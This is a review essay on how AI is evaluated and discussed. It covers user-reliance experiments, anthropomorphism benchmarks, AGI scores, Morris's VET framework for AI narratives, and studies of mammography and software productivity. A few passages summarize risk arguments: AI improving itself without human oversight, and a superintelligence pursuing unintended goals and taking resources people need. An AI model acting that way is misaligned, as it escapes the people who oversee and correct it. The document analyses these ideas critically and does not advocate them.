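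Morris and colleagues accept that profiles might confuse users and that jaggedness might disappear as AI advances. It had not disappeared by November 2026. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes a set of 544 simple prompts that tests whether models answer everyday questions correctly every time. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so 92.4% of the time. People also make mistakes on easy questions, so a human score would make this figure more meaningful.

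### How users react to uneven errors

If jaggedness makes a system hard to trust, people should object more when it fails at something easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 US adults in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a chain of three boxes to a seven-box diagram with a fork. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one, three or five failures, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earned $0.50 each time it produced the right diagram. The bidding rules encouraged them to bid what they thought that chance was worth.

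The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People bid $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161). The researchers had predicted that failures on easy diagrams would lower bids more.

They did find some signs of the predicted effect. On a questionnaire, easy failures lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard failures did (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This subgroup result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

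Anthis and colleagues suggest that people tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People don't mind that a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, because they expect it. In the experiment, participants could probably notice failures on the simplest diagrams about as easily as failures on the most complex ones, but a chatbot's errors rarely follow such a clear pattern.

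The result counts against the idea that users dislike jaggedness in itself. It is less relevant to Morris's concern that people will trust a system on tasks where they shouldn't. Publishing profiles, as she proposes, could still help if clarity is what matters, but the experiment did not test this.

The bids also suggest that people adjust too little to what they see. A risk-neutral person who expected the tool's success rate to stay the same would bid $0.45 after seeing one failure and $0.25 after seeing five. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their skill could explain why they bid less than $0.45. But bids fell by less than a quarter between the one-failure and five-failure groups, even though the tool's success rate fell by almost half.

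### Humanlike behavior in conversation

Morris also helped design a test of chatbots' tendency to act as if they were human. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measures 14 behaviors, including claims to have a body, expressions of feeling, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. Some, such as writing "I", are fairly harmless, but others may encourage people to rely too much on a chatbot or become attached to it. The autonomy scale associates this risk with AI as a collaborator.

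In this test, a language model plays the user in 960 five-turn conversations about friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning. Three models then label the humanlike behaviors in the chatbot's replies, and a behavior counts if at least two of them label it. For first-person pronouns, the test uses a simple word count instead. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large, all from 2024. In all four, the humanlike behavior was mostly relationship-building and first-person pronoun use, and it was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching.

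For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. A benchmark with one question and one answer would have missed them. This does not prove that chatbots become more humanlike as they talk, because a rare behavior with the same small chance of appearing in each of the five turns would first appear after the opening turn about 80% of the time. Better evidence of a change during conversation is that a humanlike behavior in one reply made another more likely in the next.

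The researchers then tested whether these behaviors affect real people. They instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to show either many or few of the behaviors, then had 1,101 adults talk with it for 10 to 20 minutes. On average, people rated the version showing many of the behaviors 4 out of 5 for human likeness, compared with 3.25 for the other, and described it more as they would a person. Only the instructions differed, so a developer can change how human a chatbot seems without training a new model.

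Ibrahim and colleagues compared two deliberately extreme versions in this check, so a small difference between two commercial chatbots might not matter to users. They also did not measure whether people trusted the humanlike version too much. Longer relationships with a chatbot may develop differently from a five-turn conversation.

### A single AGI score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score progress toward AGI out of 100. They define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They split cognition into ten domains, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, and give each 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

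This method has produced results for real models, which the Google DeepMind framework had not done when it appeared. It also gives a single score that anyone can follow over time. Each domain is worth at most 10 points, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. The total comes with a breakdown by domain, so readers who check it can still see the weaknesses.

The overall score can still mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, which seems close to human level, but as a shop assistant it could forget every customer overnight. Burnell and colleagues also criticize existing efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that their score does not directly predict automation.

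### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of testing AI against people. They argue that benchmarks influence what researchers build, so a field that celebrates AI beating people will build systems that replace people. They would rather measure how much AI improves a person's performance. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which making an AI as accurate as possible could make the human-AI team worse, because people struggled to predict a more complex model. In another study they cite, non-experts' writing came closer to expert quality when AI commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when AI wrote the draft for them.

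Their measures cover the quality of the joint work, how smoothly the collaboration runs, and the effect on the person, including whether they learn anything and feel in control. As a first trial, they suggest having programmers fix real software problems alone or with AI, and comparing their results with those of AI working alone. The programmers would also take a test without AI before and after, to show whether their own skills had changed.

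Tests of human-AI teams are closer to Morris's interest in real use than a cognitive profile is, but they are slow and expensive, and people differ in how well they work with AI. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use cheap tests of the AI by itself for basic screening, simulated users while a design is changing, and real participants when a system is close to release. They warn that simulated users probably understate human biases and tiredness.

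The weight given to team tests should depend on how people will use the system. These tests suit an AI consultant or collaborator, whose user is present to question its work. For an agent that works unsupervised, it matters more that the agent is reliable on its own and recognizes when to stop and wait for a person.

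## Morris's analysis of public claims about AI risk

Most people decide how far to trust AI partly from what they see in the news and on social media, and Morris thinks much of that is exaggerated. In June 2026 she published the VET Framework, a scheme for sorting claims about AI. She wrote it alone and presents it as her own opinion. She wants it to improve AI literacy, meaning the public's understanding of what AI is, what it can do and how it is changing.

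### Three dimensions and four narratives

VET stands for valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is how good or bad a speaker thinks AI is, which can reflect their feelings about technology companies or capitalism. Effectiveness is how capable and reliable they think it is. Trajectory is how fast they expect things to change, and Morris splits it into technical progress, adoption (how quickly people and organizations start using AI) and impact (how quickly that use changes society). These three parts of trajectory can move at different speeds. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs while patient trials and regulatory approval stay slow.

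She uses these dimensions to describe four narratives common in the United States:

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

The labels are Morris's own, and few people would call their own view Hype or Denial. The categories suit a single article better than a person's whole outlook, because some people fit more than one. Morris uses essays by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of Hype, but both men signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk that she discusses under Doom. She cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor under both Denial and Normalcy.

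### Hype

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes how powerful AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty. Morris objects that such visions encourage people to trust current systems too much and discourage criticism that might prevent harm. She also doubts that the benefits would arrive as quickly as the essay suggests. She argues that robotaxis have better safety records than human drivers, yet public distrust, regulation and infrastructure have delayed them. Some problems are also not mainly technical. COVID vaccines worked, for example, but many countries could not get enough of them and some people refused them.

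Amodei anticipates part of this in his essay. He writes that slow experiments, missing data, clinical trials and human institutions would limit even a very intelligent system, but he still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also writes that most people underestimate both AI's risks and its benefits. His company, Anthropic, now discusses those risks alongside proposals for limits. Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, without human oversight. Altman also wants AI companies to agree on common limits, according to remarks quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

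The charge of ignoring harm therefore fits some of these essays better than it fits their writers. The dispute about speed remains, but Morris gives no rate of her own to compare with Amodei's.

### Doom and the probability of extreme risk

For Doom, Morris chooses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would almost certainly lead to human extinction. She criticizes the book's reliance on thought experiments. She also thinks Doom narratives could turn people against safe and useful AI or inspire violence, and cites an attack on Altman's home in early 2026. These narratives may even increase trust in AI, since they describe it as extremely capable.

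Morris does not dismiss extreme risk. She wants researchers and policymakers to consider a broad range of outcomes when planning, including hypothetical ones. But she objects that media accounts may lead the public to overestimate the likelihood of "extremely low-probability events".

Morris gives no probability estimate to support the phrase "extremely low", and some of the estimates she cites are far from low. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or even 50%. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. These estimates are opinions, but they are high enough that Morris's claim needs an argument. Her claim is easier to defend for the next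 few years than for the whole period in which someone might build superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the phrase. They make a conditional claim, that extinction is the expected result if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that because developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, they cannot choose exactly what a system ends up wanting. A superintelligence with almost any goals other than the intended ones would have uses for the resources people need to live. Nobody can predict how it would win, but a beginner playing a top chess program cannot predict its moves either and still knows that it will win. To rebut this argument, Morris would need to show which step fails, and she does not try to.

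Morris also worries that Doom narratives draw attention away from nearer harms, though she acknowledges that current evidence points the other way. Hoes and Gilardi tested the idea in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some read five headlines about existential risk, others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the next experiment did not reproduce it.

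Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, even after reading the alarming headlines. This is some evidence against the idea that the public is fixated on extinction. However, the experiments tested only one brief exposure, so they cannot rule out an effect from years of coverage, or a shift in what governments and newsrooms work on.

Warnings of extinction may not move the public much, which is another problem for people who want action on extreme risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when campaigners talk about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This complicates Morris's division between policymakers, who she thinks should consider extreme risks, and the public, whom she wants to keep from exaggerating them. Elected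 policymakers may find it hard to act for long on a risk that voters seldom think about.

### Denial and the human baseline

Morris gives two versions of Denial. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that AI systems produce fluent text without understanding it. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the current technical approach will never work properly. Morris replies that AI is already useful in coding, medicine and cybersecurity, and has solved longstanding problems in mathematics. She fears that people who accept Denial will miss out on skills they need. She also sees a conflict between calling AI ineffective and warning that people will adopt it too quickly.

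Bender and Hanna have a good answer to the last point. An employer can replace staff with a system that does the job badly, and a welfare office can use a biased one to refuse claims. In both cases the harm happens because someone believed the sales pitch. They also make a substantive argument about understanding, which is that a language model learns patterns in text and readers supply the meaning.

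This argument is a weaker guide to what AI can do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, summarizes a related claim by Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell that models cannot create, only reflect, compress and remix what people have made. If "remix" is broad enough to include a new mathematical proof, the claim implies little about the limits of AI.

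Marcus takes the narrower position that larger language models alone will not be reliable, and that AI needs explicit knowledge and logical rules. He has argued that recent progress supports this view because leading systems now use symbolic tools, such as programs that run code. That is a fair defence of his preferred design, but not of his prediction that the generative AI boom was about to collapse.

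Morris's most practical objection to Denial is that AI rarely needs to be perfect to be worth using. She argues that people should compare its accuracy and cost with those of current practice, including the mistakes and biases of human doctors and officials.

Morris cites a Swedish trial that shows why the comparison matters. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With AI, the system helped radiologists spot cancers and was used to decide whether one or two of them should read each scan.

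| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI missed almost one cancer in five, while standard screening missed more than one in four. The difference in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant, but the results showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse on that measure.

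The trial supports using AI alongside radiologists but is not evidence for removing them. It also had an unusually clear standard for a correct answer, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. Morris applies the same argument to officials who allocate public resources, where people may disagree about which decisions are correct. Even with a clear standard, making fewer mistakes may not be enough if the remaining ones are more severe or mainly affect one group.

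### Normalcy and the speed of change

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and personal computers, which took decades to spread and raise productivity. Morris considers this the least extreme of the four narratives but thinks it could make people complacent. She cites AI's recent results in mathematics, AI companies' efforts to automate their own research, and Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld because it found so many critical security flaws.

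Later evidence on technical progress mostly favours her. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed data on 13 OpenAI models for METR, which evaluates AI. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, before further training turns it into an assistant. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

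That does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Two broader capability indices show no such break, according to a later METR note described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss also does not capture gains from later training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the jump may partly reflect OpenAI catching up after two years of trouble with pretraining. In April, however, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong signs of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

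Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this. In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a more capable model affects society only after a long chain of events. They say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to shape them. They apply this even to AI that improves itself, and Narayanan repeated the point in remarks published by O'Reilly. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos arguably supports their argument, since the company limited the danger by controlling who could use the model.

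Evidence from people using AI at work is a better test of their view. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total use did not.

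The researchers explain the gap by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code and prepare it for release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one cannot replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model, with code *C* and human work *H* given equal weight, output *Y* is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

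If *C* and *H* both start at 1, raising code by 180% increases output by about 24%. Unlimited code would increase output by only 26%, because reviewers could not keep up.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Morris has long wanted her field to address this difficulty of checking an AI system's work, and better ways to check code could speed up AI's impact.

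The software study does not prove that impact will stay slow. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the study leaves out programs companies build for internal use, and that its researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. A 30% rise in releases is also large for tools that have existed for only a few years. Still, the evidence supports Morris's claims about technical progress more than her claims about impact. The strongest evidence she cites for fast impact is layoffs at software companies and slower hiring of junior programmers.

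### Limits of the framework

Morris argues from examples she chose. She did not collect a sample of articles, have several people classify them, or check whether those people agreed. Her paper therefore cannot show how common each narrative is or whether the books and essays she picked are typical.

Her diagram also combines effectiveness and trajectory into one axis, because she thinks they usually go together. She acknowledges that Normalcy is an exception. Another exception is the belief that AI could cause catastrophe, but only in the distant future. Morris suggests that some signatories of the 2023 extinction statement may have held this belief, but none of her four narratives describes it.

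The AI Now Institute objects more broadly to organizing debate around AGI at all. It argues that the promise of AGI makes the industry's current course seem inevitable, attracts investment, and lets companies justify present harms with vague future benefits. Eric Schmidt, for example, has dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. The institute thinks warnings of extinction also help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful. Morris partly agrees, since she also thinks Doom leads people to overestimate AI.

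The institute's doubts about AI's abilities have held up poorly, but its argument about power does not depend on them. If AGI is close, it matters even more who controls it and who pays for it. Morris treats attitudes to capitalism and inequality as one part of valence, so a reader using VET could record the institute as negative about AI without considering its main question of who benefits from talk about AGI.
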